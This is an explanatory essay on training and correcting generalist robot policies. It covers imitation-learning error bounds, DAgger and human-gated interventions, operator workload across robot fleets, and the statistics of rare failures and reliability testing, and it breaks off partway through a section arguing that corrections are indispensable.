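# Whether Human Correction Can Scale to Generalist Robot Policies

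## How people train and correct generalist robot policies

A robot policy is the rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. In older automation, an engineer designs this rule for one machine and one job. A generalist policy is a single learned controller meant to do many tasks, often on several kinds of robot. It learns from a large set of recorded examples, and the user picks the task with an ordinary sentence. Robots running these policies still fail often enough that a person commonly stands by to take control when something goes wrong, and engineers use recordings of these interventions to train the next version. Roboticists disagree about whether the need for human correction is temporary or permanent.

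Most current generalist policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides them into a part that encodes the images, the words and the robot's joint readings, a central network that combines these, and a part that produces motor commands. The central network is now nearly always a vision-language model, which is first trained on pictures and text from the internet. Google built RT-2, an early landmark, by adding symbols for movements to the vocabulary of such a model, so that it could output robot movements as well as text.

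*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence with a vision-language backbone of about 4 billion parameters and another 860 million for movement. In the experiments, the model takes in images from three cameras, the positions of two arms and a prompt such as "make me an espresso". It outputs joint angles and gripper commands at 50 per second, grouped into short batches called action chunks. At a slower rate, it also outputs a phrase for the next sub-task, such as "pick up the coffee cup", which guides the movements. The company pre-trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots.

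Demonstrations usually come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot directly while a computer records the images and commands. Training a network to reproduce those commands is called imitation learning. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats every recorded moment as a separate prediction problem. To make a general model reliable at one task or site, engineers fine-tune it by continuing its training on data from that task or site. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık says each task usually needs hundreds of high-quality demonstrations, and regards this as a major bottleneck outside the laboratory.

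Reinforcement learning trains the policy on outcomes instead. The robot tries the task, a person or an automated system scores the attempt, and training shifts the policy towards actions that led to better scores, or rewards. Amin and colleagues' method, RECAP, combines reinforcement learning with demonstrations and human corrections. In RECAP, the robot loses one point per time step and receives a large fixed penalty if the attempt fails. A second network, called a value function, estimates from the current images how much reward is still to come. Under this scoring, the estimate is effectively a guess at how many steps remain before success, so a sudden drop in the estimated reward marks the moment when something went wrong. Reinforcement learning can use the robot's own attempts without anyone showing the right action, though a person usually still has to label which attempts worked.

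### Why imitation drifts

When a skilled person demonstrates shirt folding, the recordings show shirts being folded correctly. If the trained policy closes its gripper a centimetre too far along the sleeve, the cloth ends up in a position that no demonstration covers. The policy has to extrapolate, so its next command is more likely to be wrong, and that error moves the shirt even further from the training data. Errors compound this way because a robot's actions affect its next inputs, whereas a spam filter's wrong verdict on one message does not change the next message.

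Ross and Bagnell, in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out in 2010 how fast the damage can grow with the length of the job, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restated the result beside a remedy. Take a job of T steps, each costing between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert's, averaged over the situations that the expert gets into. Write J for the expected total cost. Then

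J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, or one disagreement in a thousand moves, the policy can spoil up to 100² × 0.001 = 10 extra steps on average, a tenth of the job. T is squared because the policy may never recover from a mistake. If all its errors fall on the first move, the chance of an error there is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, and that error spoils all 100 steps, for an average of 10. Errors spread evenly over the job would spoil about half as many steps, since an error at step 40 spoils only the 61 steps from there on.

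Now suppose one measures ε on the situations that the policy itself gets into. Ross and colleagues prove that in this case

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the job if the expert handles everything after it, so it measures how hard a mistake is to recover from. The proof uses a series of runs in which the policy starts and the expert takes over, with each handover one step later than the last. Each one-step delay adds at most u to the cost, and only if the policy and expert disagree at that step. After T delays the policy does the whole job, and the total added cost is at most uTε. For T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 1, this bound is 0.1, compared with 10 for cloning.

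The hundredfold gap overstates how much the remedy helps. It assumes the same ε in both formulas, but a policy that errs once in a thousand moves in the expert's tidy situations may err far more often in its own messier ones, and further training would have to bring that rate down. The gap also depends on u. If an expert can get things back to normal within a few steps, u stays small however long the job is. But once a robot has knocked a full glass off the table, the expert can't undo it. If u grows as large as T, the second bound becomes T²ε, the same as the first, and the advantage disappears.

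The argument above suits choices from a list (left, right, jump), where "the same action as the expert" has a clear meaning. Robot arms are harder because joint angles are continuous, and no network reproduces them exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for some such problems a cloned policy's error grows exponentially with the length of the job, and that longer demonstrations do not help. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), no change to the learning procedure alone avoids this, so that paper turns to the two remedies in its title. These are worst-case results, and they do not show how close shirt folding comes to the worst case.

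The performance of cloned policies levels off in practice. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, cite an earlier system that put a shirt on a hanger 75% of the time after training on 5,345 demonstrations (about 89 hours). They attribute the plateau more to the content of the data than to its quantity. In a sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot recordings, only 3.68% of episodes contained any recovery from a mistake.

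### DAgger, and who decides when to step in

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. A first policy is trained on demonstrations and then allowed to act, and the expert labels each situation it reached with the right action. These labels are added to the data, a new policy is trained on everything, and the process repeats. The training set gradually fills with situations the policy itself gets into, paired with the expert's actions. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one policy in the series meets the uTε bound to within a constant that does not grow with T. In a hundred-step job that constant could easily outweigh the 0.1. The guarantee also assumes that some policy of the chosen type can imitate the expert well in the situations visited, a condition that the survey *Physical AI* (2026) stresses.

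Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. For Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program, which can keep supplying the correct action without tiring. People are worse at this. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that in DAgger's simplest form the person's chosen action is never carried out, so the person steers without feeling any effect. In the mixed form, control switches at random between person and policy, which feels like a lag in the steering. They expect both to make the person's answers less accurate, and compare the problem to pilots who over-correct until the aircraft oscillates. Both forms are also risky because they let a partly trained policy drive a real car.

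Their alternative, human-gated DAgger, leaves the switch to the person. The operator watches, takes over on judging the situation unsafe, keeps sole control until things are back in order, and then returns control. In symbols, g = 1 when the situation lies outside the set that the person regards as acceptable and g = 0 otherwise, and the system carries out

g × (the person's action) + (1 − g) × (the policy's action)

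Only the moments with g = 1 enter the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on weaving between stationary cars on a two-lane road. All the policies were first trained by cloning 10,000 expert actions, then went through five rounds of about 2,000 more. In the trial on a real car with simulated obstacles, the purely cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. The DAgger policy had one of each, and the human-gated policy had neither. The trial involved so little driving that Kelly and colleagues treat it as a hint that the method deserves more testing, though their simulator runs gave similar results.

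The uTε bound requires expert answers from the whole range of situations that the policy reaches, but under human gating the person watching supplies them only where something looks alarming. Kelly and colleagues prove no comparable bound for human gating, and they warn that it does not suit tasks in which people cannot spot danger and react quickly. In their experiment, they also trained several networks side by side and logged how much these disagreed each time a person took over. When they later started the car in situations above the typical level of disagreement, it collided about twelve times as often as in situations below it. A robot can therefore ask for help itself, as in ThriftyDAgger, which requests a person in unfamiliar situations or when the robot's estimated chance of finishing the task is low.

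The scheme also relies on the operator to intervene at the right time and choose good actions. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with teleoperation supervised simulated robots on three tasks, and they tended to intervene when progress stalled. By the study's reference measure, their action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, which is an improvement overall but far short of the flawless expert assumed in the theory.

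### One intervention, second by second

Hugging Face's *Human-In-the-Loop Data Collection*, a guide to the company's LeRobot software, uses T-shirt folding as its example. One episode might run as follows, with illustrative times.

- 0 to 23 seconds: The policy folds and the operator watches, with a foot near a pedal. At about second 21 the left gripper pinches two layers of cloth where it should hold one, and begins to pull.
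- 23 seconds: The operator presses the pedal. The robot holds its position, and the operator's control arms move by themselves to match it. The software records nothing during the pause.
- 25 seconds: A second press gives the operator control. The recovery comes first: open the gripper, let the cloth drop, and bring the arm back above the flat shirt, a position the policy knows well.
- 29 seconds: The operator picks up the single layer and completes the fold.
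- 35 seconds: The operator hands control back, and the policy carries on from the shirt as it now lies.
- 60 seconds: The shirt is done. The operator saves the episode and lays out the next shirt.

The pause at second 23 guards against a mismatch between the operator's pose and the robot's at takeover. *ROVE* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, cites work in which this mismatch caused abrupt jumps and worse behaviour afterwards. Hu and colleagues avoid the problem with a clutch. While the operator holds a button, the arm copies the hand's movement relative to where the hand was when the operator pressed the button, so the operator's and robot's poses never need to match.

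At the guide's 30 frames per second, this minute produces 1,740 frames, 300 of them from the operator. Hugging Face fine-tunes on all 1,740 together with the original demonstrations. Human-gated DAgger uses only the operator's 300. Hu and colleagues would also keep only those 300, but would end the episode at second 35, because everything after that comes from a mixture of person and policy that the policy will not encounter when it works alone. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, keep the whole episode but give more weight to the operator's frames and less to the seconds just before the takeover, reasoning that a person who steps in has seen the robot going wrong.

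Training then produces a new policy, which goes back to work and fails in new ways. Hu and colleagues needed six such rounds for shirt hanging, and after about five hours of data in total their policy succeeded in 78.3% of 60 trials. That is close to the result of the 89-hour system on a similar but not identical set-up. They credit the recovery phase. Returning to a familiar position is easier to learn than finishing from an unfamiliar one, and it gives the robot another attempt. If each attempt at a step succeeds 60% of the time and failures do no lasting harm, at least one of three attempts will succeed about 94% of the time.

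### Five jobs behind one phrase

"Human in the loop" covers everything the operator did in that minute. It runs together five jobs:

- Correcting: showing the right action so that the policy can learn it. This has an effect only if someone trains on the recording.
- Rescuing: saving the job in hand. The customer gets a folded shirt even if nobody keeps the recording.
- Resetting: putting objects back so that the robot can try again.
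- Judging: deciding whether an attempt succeeded, or which of two was better.
- Supervising: choosing what the robot practises, and having the ability and the authority to stop it.

Existing systems already separate correcting a robot from judging its attempts. Amin and colleagues list success labels, interventions and resets as separate kinds of human effort on which their method relies, and they used no corrections in one T-shirt experiment. In *PAKT* (2026), a person holds down a button to pause the policy and guide the arm, while a learned classifier counts an attempt as a success if it scores above 0.85. Bıyık describes the reverse case, in which a user never moves the robot and only says which of two attempts was better. These comparisons are easy to give, but each carries little information, so the robot may need more of them.

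The five terms describe what an act accomplishes, and one act can fit several of them. If an operator straightens a shirt mid-fold by controlling the robot's arms while the recorder is running, she both rescues the fold and corrects the policy. If she uses her own hands, she rescues the job by resetting part of the scene, but the log contains no robot action to imitate. Her help also makes the attempt harder to judge, because the policy has not shown that it can straighten the shirt itself. Hu and colleagues train on the policy's own movements only from attempts that succeeded without human help.

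A remote worker can rescue a picking job without driving the arm, by clicking on the right parcel in a picture of the bin to override the robot's choice. If the picture and the click go into the training data, the click also becomes a correction, but only of which parcel to pick, not how to grasp it. *RoboPrompt* (2026) is similar. A small model translates sparse human prompts into movements for a larger policy, and the guided attempts become training data without any teleoperation. The robot's behaviour matched the prompt at least 95% of the time with three different underlying policies. *RoboPrompt* also acknowledges that a good correction may require movements that the underlying policy cannot reliably produce. Clicking mainly helps a robot that grasps well but chooses the wrong parcel.

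The hardest of these cases may be when a person says "use the other arm". A VLA accepts text, so the words can act as a new instruction that rescues the current task without changing the policy. To correct the policy as well, the system has to work out whether the advice applies only to the lid the robot is handling, to every lid, or to anything on the left of the table. *OopsieRecover* (2026) attempts this. A person fixes a failed lid closure and describes the intended behaviour, and a vision-language model proposes explanations of what prompted the takeover. The aim is for the correction to apply in similar circumstances without biasing the policy elsewhere. The speaker may instead have noticed that one arm is overheating, in which case the sentence is supervision and is unrelated to the quality of the robot's movements.

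### Temporary aid or lasting requirement

One view is that human correction is temporary. Each round removes the most common failures, the remaining ones occur less often, and eventually the robot improves from its own attempts or is good enough. Liu and colleagues built their system on this expectation, and one of its stated goals is to reduce the human workload over time. A driving experiment by Kelly and colleagues showed the pattern on a small scale. Its last round of human-gated training produced fewer human labels than earlier rounds because the policy had learned to avoid trouble, though the road contained only stationary cars. Another reason to reduce human correction is that, according to *HIL-UMI* (2026), corrections on physical robots tie up hardware and operators, which limits how many users and places can contribute at once.

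The opposing view is that robots will keep meeting unfamiliar situations. Bıyık writes that deployed robots "will inevitably make mistakes" and wants them to go on learning from the people who step in. *BEE* (2026) argues that where a millimetre's error undoes all earlier progress, unrestricted trial and error on a real robot is too expensive, which "makes human corrections indispensable". The theory behind DAgger lends the view some support. The ε in the DAgger bound refers to the situations that a policy meets in one setting. In another kitchen the old figure no longer applies, and finding the new one means letting the robot work there, presumably with someone watching.

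The answer may differ across the five jobs. Correcting seems the most likely to shrink as robots improve, since better general training or better learning from the robot's own attempts would each reduce the need for a person to show the action. Rescuing depends on u as well as on ε. A robot that spoils one fold in a thousand can just start the shirt again, but a robot with the same error rate around hot oil needs someone within reach, so rescues could outlast corrections in kitchens and end early in laundries. Resetting depends partly on how the work is organized. A laundry with a steady supply of shirts needs no one to restore the scene, but a laboratory that runs many attempts from the same starting position needs a person to do it until a robot can.

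A classifier can take over routine judging, but a person still sets the standard. Amin and colleagues at one point tightened theirs to count a folded T-shirt only if the collar was centred and facing up, a rule the robot would not have discovered through practice. Supervising is the job least tied to the robot's skill, because the power to stop a robot does not make up for a movement it has yet to learn. A long record of good folding therefore helps predict how often anyone will need that power, but it is only weak evidence that nobody should have it.

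## What it would mean for human correction to scale

Whether human correction is a temporary aid depends partly on what one measures. A company adding robots wants to know how much operator time each robot uses, since that determines whether a thousand robots need ten people or five hundred. A company adding tasks wants to know how much human time each new task takes. Anyone using a robot near hot oil wants to know what it takes to reduce failures from one in a hundred attempts to one in a thousand, and then to one in ten thousand. These measures don't necessarily improve together. For example, an update that halves the operator's work per robot also makes the remaining failures rarer, so examples for the next update take longer to collect.

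### Human time per robot

Suppose that N robots are working, that each needs an intervention λ times an hour, and that each intervention takes an operator h hours. The h covers the whole interruption: switching to the robot, working out from the camera images what went wrong, and driving the arm. The fleet then creates N·λ·h hours of operator work every hour, and one operator can do at most one hour of it, so

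operators on duty ≥ N·λ·h

If a hundred robots each need two minutes of help three times an hour, they need 600 minutes of help every hour, which takes at least ten operators.

The product λ·h is the share of a robot's time that requires a person. According to figures from the robotics company Ultra, robots are under human control for 3.6% of their working time. If λ·h includes no other human time, one operator can cover at most 27 robots (1/0.036 ≈ 27.8). A million such robots would need 36,000 operators on duty at any moment. Running them day and night would take about four times as many operators in total, since a week has 168 hours and a full-time worker covers about 40 of them.

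Under this formula, ten times as many robots need ten times as many operators unless λ or h falls. For 36 operators to look after a million robots instead of a thousand, the human share would have to drop from 3.6% to 0.0036%. People who expect correction to fade away are assuming that data from the larger fleet will reduce the human share about as fast as the fleet grows.

Staffing at the ceiling of 27 robots per operator would also be unwise, because calls for help don't arrive evenly. Suppose one operator covers ten robots that each need help 3.6% of the time, independently of one another. The chance that none needs help at a given moment is 0.964¹⁰, or 69%, and the chance that exactly one does is 26%, so about 5% of the time two or more need help at once and at least one has to wait. With 27 robots, this happens a quarter of the time. Pooling operators reduces the waiting. Seven operators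 sharing a hundred robots would leave some robot waiting only about 3% of the time, with fewer than one operator for every ten robots. But pooling only works if any operator can reach any robot, which in practice means working remotely.

The most fragile assumption here is that robots need help independently of one another. Robots in a fleet run the same policy, so a bad update or a supplier's new packaging can affect all of them within the same hour. An operator with ten robots may then get ten calls. A fixed λ also hides the difference between a robot that has worked at one site for a year and one that arrived yesterday, and a fast-growing fleet has many new robots.

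Time under human control also understates h. If an operator spends 30 seconds working out what happened before driving for a minute, a robot under human control 3.6% of the time takes up 5.4% of a person's time, and the ceiling drops from 27 robots per person to 18.

The formula's largest omission is the work of noticing when a robot needs help. It counts only the time spent helping and assumes that the robot calls whenever it should. Under human-gated DAgger, where the person decides when to step in, somebody has to watch every robot all the time, so λ·h hardly affects the human time required. A failure that nobody notices adds nothing to N·λ·h, so a robot that never asks for help appears to need little human time.

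*Reverse to Advance* (2026) applies the same formula to one robot's measured times on four tasks. On the test-tube task, the hardest to supervise, the robot's attempts took 1,365 seconds, including 42 seconds of human intervention. At that rate, ten robots would keep one operator busy 30.8% of the time, compared with 8.5% for ten robots on the easiest task. These are projections from a single robot, and the paper warns that an average does not limit how many robots need help at the same time or how long they wait.

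*HELP* (2026) describes an arrangement in actual use with a much lower ratio, in which two people supervise twelve robots, or six robots per person. A teleoperator wears a headset and takes over whichever robot needs it. A floor operator resets the scenes and uses a keyboard to flag robots that are in trouble, and a predictive model flags some as well. The floor operator spends the day resetting and supervising, and N·λ·h leaves out that work if h covers only corrections.

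### Choosing which robot gets the operator

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) formalizes the problem of dividing human help among many robots as Interactive Fleet Learning. N robots run one shared policy in separate workspaces, and M people, far fewer than N, are available to help. At every time step, an allocation rule assigns each person to at most one robot. If the robot can still move usefully, the person drives it, and the recording becomes training data for the whole fleet. If the robot is stuck, for example on its back, the person resets it.

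They score an allocation rule by its return on human effort:

(M/N) × (the fleet's total reward) / (1 + total human time)

In their experiments, each completed task earns one point. Apart from the 1 in the denominator, which only prevents division by zero, the score is the output per robot divided by the help given per person. If a hundred robots fold 6,000 shirts while ten people spend a total of 30 hours helping them, the score is 60 shirts per robot divided by 3 hours per person, or 20. It leaves out the hours people spend waiting for a call, so doubling the staff while output and helping time stay the same doubles the score. The score measures how well a rule uses people's attention, and a company would have to work out its wage bill separately.

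Their own rule sends people first to robots that are stuck, then to robots in unfamiliar situations (where several copies of the policy disagree), and then to robots that a learned estimate marks as likely to get stuck soon. For an opening period, though, people leave stuck robots alone and teach a smaller number of working ones. Early in training, a person's time is better spent correcting robots than resetting them, because a robot with a poor policy will soon get stuck again after a reset, while an hour of teaching improves every robot.

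The main experiment had 100 simulated robots and 10 supervisors on three tasks: a walking humanoid, a walking four-legged robot, and a hand that turns a cube. The new rule produced more completed tasks than any alternative on all three, and up to 8.8 times the return on human effort. Hoque and colleagues then varied the number of supervisors between 1 and 50. On the walking tasks, a single supervisor did almost nothing but resets, because the robots fell over faster than one person could pick them up. Here N·λ·h > M, so the queue grows, nobody teaches, and nothing lowers λ. Ten supervisors gave the highest return, and the gain from going beyond 25 was tiny.

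However, the supervisors in these simulations were programs that already knew how to do the tasks. They never tired, switched between robots instantly, and always knew what each robot was doing. Hoque and colleagues list the last two among their model's assumptions, and both make h smaller than it would be with people. In their test on real hardware, two people supervised four robot arms pushing cubes. The new rule did better there too, but by a small margin. One reason they give is that a person may push a cube in either of two equally good ways, which makes the policy uncertain when it doesn't need help.

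Using supervisors' attention well during training also didn't always produce the best policy. After training, the robots ran with no more teaching, only resets. The humanoids trained under the new rule completed 771 walks, close to the expert program's 894. On the cube task, the figures were 6,033 for the new rule and 21,609 for the expert program. A rule that had assigned supervisors at random did better than the new rule, with 7,360.

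Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023), an article based on the same work, describes robots outnumbering people by ten to one or more, with the need for supervision decreasing over time. The ten-to-one ratio was a setting in the simulations, and no one in these experiments supervised ten robots.

### Letting the robot call

A robot can also request help based on a time limit instead of disagreement between networks. *Genie Centurion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) breaks each task into steps and uses a network called the Task Sentinel to decide, from the camera image and the instruction, whether the current step is finished. If it isn't finished within a set time, the robot waits for an operator. The network isn't trained to recognize failures because there are too many kinds and the mix changes as the policy improves, whereas a finished step looks much the same throughout. As a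 result, a robot that drops lettuce two seconds into a step keeps going until the time runs out. That delay is harmless with lettuce but could be dangerous with a hot pan.

Once called, the operator can press a button to rewind the robot. The robot records its last three seconds of positions and replays them in reverse, so the arms return to where they were before the mistake. The operator then shows the right movement, and the policy trains only on these human segments. Rewinding reverses only the robot's motion, so it allows a second try when a connector is held at the wrong angle but can't undo a water spill.

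Whether rewinding helps depends on how good the policy already is. On a sandwich-making task, starting from a policy that succeeded 20% of the time, correcting directly from the failed position led to a score of 0.69, and rewinding first led to 0.50. Starting from a policy at 80%, rewinding did better, with 0.91 against 0.84 for direct correction. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a weak policy first has to learn to recover from mistakes, while a strong one gains more from clean first attempts.

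The comparison between the system and ordinary teleoperation covered four tasks: making a sandwich, inserting a connector, heating food in a microwave and typing on a small keyboard. Each task began with 20 full demonstrations, followed by rounds of 20 corrected attempts. After 60 to 120 recordings per task, the policies completed more than 90% of the steps. Policies trained on the same number of full demonstrations averaged 38%. On average, correction needed 44.5% as many frames as teleoperation to reach the same score.

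The most useful result on operator load comes from a smaller test in which one person supervised two robots making sandwiches. Wang and colleagues measured how long the robots waited after a call and converted this into an efficiency score, which would reach its maximum of 2.0 if neither robot ever waited. The last two columns below apply N·λ·h to their intervention rates.

| Policy's success rate | Share of frames under intervention | Efficiency (maximum 2.0) | Operators needed for two robots | Most robots one operator could cover |
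|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 47% | 1.86 | 0.94 | 2 |
| 60% | 39% | 1.90 | 0.78 | 2 |
| 80% | 27% | 1.92 | 0.54 | 3 |

An efficiency of 1.86 means that the robots seldom waited, not that the operator had time to spare. With interventions on 47% of frames, two robots took up nearly all of one person's time. Even the policy with 80% success would let one person cover at most three robots. The trend is in the right direction, and the operator still drove far less than in full teleoperation, where two robots need two people. But this is far from 27 robots per person, let alone a human share that shrinks as fast as the fleet grows.

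### What a larger fleet learns from corrections

A larger fleet needs more operators, but it also produces more corrections, and if these lower λ, they offset some of the added need for operators. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tested the extent of this effect with fleets of different sizes. The robots practised five tasks, including charging a phone, packing one into its box, and putting screws into a stool. Operators corrected them as in human-gated DAgger. Each robot collected data for the same length of time regardless of fleet size, so larger fleets collected more data.

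On the harder tasks, correcting a single robot sometimes left the policy worse than before, perhaps because it learned the habits of one machine and one operator. Adding robots helped at first, but then success levelled off on charging and packing and fell on the stool task. The paper suggests that people may have been unable to monitor and correct so many robots properly, but it also mentions changes in the data, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Telling whether the limit was operators' attention or what corrections can teach would require a run that adds operators along with robots.

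The paper's own method stops collecting corrections after this stage and trains on the robots' successful attempts instead. On phone packing it reached 86.7% with 16 robots and 98.3% with 96. The operators no longer had to correct the robots, but they still marked every attempt as a success or a failure, put the objects back and watched for danger. The 96-robot run lasted from 10:37 to 18:30, and all the robots stood still from 12:00 to 13:00 while the operators had lunch.

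A reset takes operator time, as a correction does, so the load formula applies to it too. Packing a phone takes two to three minutes. If putting everything back took 20 seconds (an invented figure), each robot would need a person for 20 seconds out of every 170 or so, and 96 robots would need at least twelve people for resets alone. A factory line that delivers the next empty box would avoid most of this work.

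### Human time per task

Suppose it takes 720 trials, with a person ready to intervene, to make a policy good at one task, which is the scale of one experiment with Amin and colleagues' RECAP. If learning one task doesn't help with any other, 1,000 tasks need 720,000 trials. At two minutes each, that is 24,000 hours, or about twelve years of full-time work for one person with one robot. A large company could easily spread that work over a team. But if the work has to be repeated wherever the kitchen, the lighting or the brand of coffee machine is different, a thousand tasks at a thousand sites would take 12,000 working years.

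How much human time per task falls depends on transfer, meaning how much training on one task or site improves performance on others. Partial transfer lowers the total, but the total still grows roughly in proportion to the number of tasks. If the first task takes 720 trials and each later one a tenth of that, 1,000 tasks take about 73,000, and the next thousand take another 72,000. For human time per task to approach zero, the time each new task needs has to keep falling, so that the thousandth takes much less than the hundredth.

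The starting model in Genie Centurion had trained on more than a million recordings of 217 tasks. Wang and colleagues report that it seldom had trouble reaching for an object, and that its failures came in the last movement, such as the grasp or the insertion. General training had covered reaching, which the tasks share, but each of the four tasks still needed 60 to 120 recordings of its own for the last movement.

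In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used the pooled experience of 16 two-armed robots, working at the same time, to update one policy for eight tasks. Four were grocery tasks, such as restocking a freezer. The other four were brewing tea, making juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes, which took three to five minutes each. Operators stepped in where they judged it necessary. Each finished attempt went to a central computer, typically within 41 seconds. Training drew about half of its examples from this new data and half from older recordings, and the robots received the improved policy while they worked.

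The method uses reinforcement learning with a single signal, whether the attempt succeeded. Like RECAP, it relies on a network that learns from past attempts to predict how well things are likely to turn out. With data from many robots, a plain average would be misleading. If a dataset contains ten ways of lifting a teapot lid, eight that usually lead to failure (worth 0.2 each) and two that usually lead to success (worth 0.9 each), the average is 0.34, which makes success look unlikely even though two of the ways usually work. The network instead learns the full spread of values, and the method uses a value near the top, here 0.9, or a lower one when the spread is wide and the estimate is uncertain. On the long tasks, replacing this with a single estimate lowered the final score from 0.91 to 0.78.

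Each method that learned from new robot data got about 60 robot-hours per round of collection. The policy trained only on demonstrations scored 0.76 on average across the eight tasks. Human-gated DAgger and a version of RECAP both reached 0.85, and the new method reached 0.95. The gap was widest on the long tasks, where the new method scored 0.91 and human-gated DAgger scored 0.73. On the tea task, human-gated DAgger did slightly worse than the policy it started from. Wang and colleagues suspect that corrections from different people were inconsistent and covered too few situations.

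For the long tasks, these scores are averages over steps, with half marks for a step that needed a second try. If every lost mark came from a failed step and failures were independent, a robot scoring 0.91 would finish a six-step job without a failure about 57% of the time. Such a robot would be useful but would still need supervision.

The paper reports robot-hours but neither the number of operators nor the share of time they spent in control, so the human time behind the result can't be calculated from N·λ·h. Before the fleet began practising, the training data included 337 hours of demonstrations and another 188 hours in which people deliberately steered robots into awkward situations. That makes 525 hours of people driving robots, or about 66 hours per task, in addition to the 60 hours of fleet practice. At the same rate, 1,000 tasks would need about 66,000 hours. Every task in the test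 was also in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether a ninth task would have needed less human time.

### Human time per step of reliability

Robots that have mastered a task still fail at it in odd ways. A few kinds of failure account for most of the trouble, while many others each occur very rarely. Engineers call these rare failures the long tail. The Robohub article treats it as inevitable that robots will meet situations missing from their data. How much human correction the long tail requires depends on how many kinds of rare failure there are and how often each occurs, as a made-up example shows.

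Suppose that a robot's most common kind of failure spoils one attempt in 100, the second most common one in 400, the third one in 900, and the kth one in 100·k², for a total failure rate of about 1.6%. Suppose also that 20 corrections fix any one kind. Fixing the ten most common kinds takes 200 corrections and lowers the failure rate to about one in 1,000. Lowering it to one in 10,000 requires fixing the 100 most common kinds, which takes 2,000 corrections. Each further tenfold reduction in the failure rate multiplies the total number of corrections by ten.

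The number of attempts needed to observe the failures grows even faster. The tenth most common kind occurs once in 10,000 attempts, so collecting 20 examples takes 200,000 attempts. The hundredth occurs once in a million, so 20 examples take 20 million. A thousand robots making one attempt a minute would reach 20 million in two weeks, while a single robot would need 38 years. Over the same period, operators' work per robot falls from about 160 rescues per 10,000 attempts to one. Human correction would therefore be shrinking if measured by rescues per robot, but growing if measured by the corrections needed for the next tenfold gain.

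Correction would scale better if the tail of failures were thinner. If each kind of failure were half as common as the one before, a tenfold gain in reliability would require curing only three or four more kinds, with some 70 corrections, however reliable the robot already was. Corrections that cure several kinds at once would have a similar effect. Much of the disagreement about whether correction is temporary is therefore about the shape of the tail, which a company can start to measure from a log of its failures.

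A method known as the Good–Turing estimate, after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next failure will be of a kind nobody has seen before:

chance of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (all failures so far)

If a laundry's log holds 200 failures, and 20 kinds appear in it only once, about one in ten of the coming failures will be of a new kind. We can estimate this by removing a random failure from the log and checking whether its kind appears among the rest. For 20 of the 200 entries it doesn't, so the chance is 10%. Making the log four times as long would halve this chance with the thick tail in the example above, and cut it to roughly a quarter with the thin one.

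The estimate depends on how finely failures are sorted into kinds. Someone who records "pinched two layers, left sleeve" and "pinched two layers, right sleeve" as separate kinds will find far more new kinds than someone who groups them together. The failures also have to come from the same policy in the same conditions. Retraining removes the common kinds first, so a log that spans several versions of the policy makes the current version's failures look more familiar than they are.

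Showing that a robot has become reliable itself takes many trials. Suppose the robot completes n trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out p with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, so n must be at least about 3/p, a result known as the rule of three. Showing a failure rate under one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and under one in a million takes about three million. If one failure occurs, the one-in-a-thousand claim requires about 4,700 trials.

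Robot experiments are far smaller than this. *Learning from Fleet Experience* tested each policy 120 times, which is a lot for the field, and its 98.3% success rate on phone packing means two failures in 120 trials. Even with no failures, 120 trials would only have supported a failure rate below 2.5%. At two and a half minutes per phone, 3,000 trials would take one robot 125 hours, and a person would have to reset the scene and judge each result. Those trials would cover only one task on one kind of table.

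Strictly speaking, the 3,000 trials also have to come from one unchanged policy. In an eight-hour run of *Learning while Deploying*, 16 robots made 1,604 attempts in total, about half the number needed to support the one-in-a-thousand claim for a single task, and the policy kept changing throughout. Adding up trials across versions is only safe if updates never make a policy worse, and they sometimes do. When *Learning from Fleet Experience* had just eight robots practising without corrections, the new policies for the stool and the phone box were less reliable than the ones they replaced.

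## The argument that corrections are indispensable

Robots that practise without corrections can get worse, as the eight-robot runs with the stool and the phone box showed. Results like these make it tempting to conclude that a person has to show a robot what to do. *BEE* draws that conclusion for tasks in which a millimetre's error undoes all earlier progress. A general version of the argument has four premises:

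- Uncovered situations: a deployed policy gets into situations that its demonstrations lack.
- Costly trial and error: finding the right action there by trying things out on a real robot takes too long or does too much damage.
- Capable teachers: a person can take control and show the right action.
- A steady supply: new tasks keep producing such situations.

If all four hold, people will keep correcting robots for as long as robots take on new work, even if no single task needs correction forever. A laundry might stop correcting its folding robots after a month, while the industry as a whole corrects more robots every year.

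### Situations the demonstrations lack

The premise that robots meet situations the demonstrations don't cover has the most support. Compounding errors give a theoretical reason to expect such situations. In Physical Intelligence's summary of its RECAP work, Amin and colleagues describe one from box assembly, where flattened boxes sometimes stick together, so the robot picks up several and has to put the extra ones back. They write that demonstrations alone can fairly easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but that getting it to succeed every time this way is very hard.

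One reply is that people could demonstrate the awkward situations in advance, as operators did for 188 hours in *Learning while Deploying*, but then they have to guess which mistakes the robot will make. Letting the robot run removes the guesswork, because its own errors lead it into those situations. So the premise is a good reason to train on what happens while the robot is in control, but not yet a reason for a person to take over, since the robot's attempts cover those situations even without intervention.

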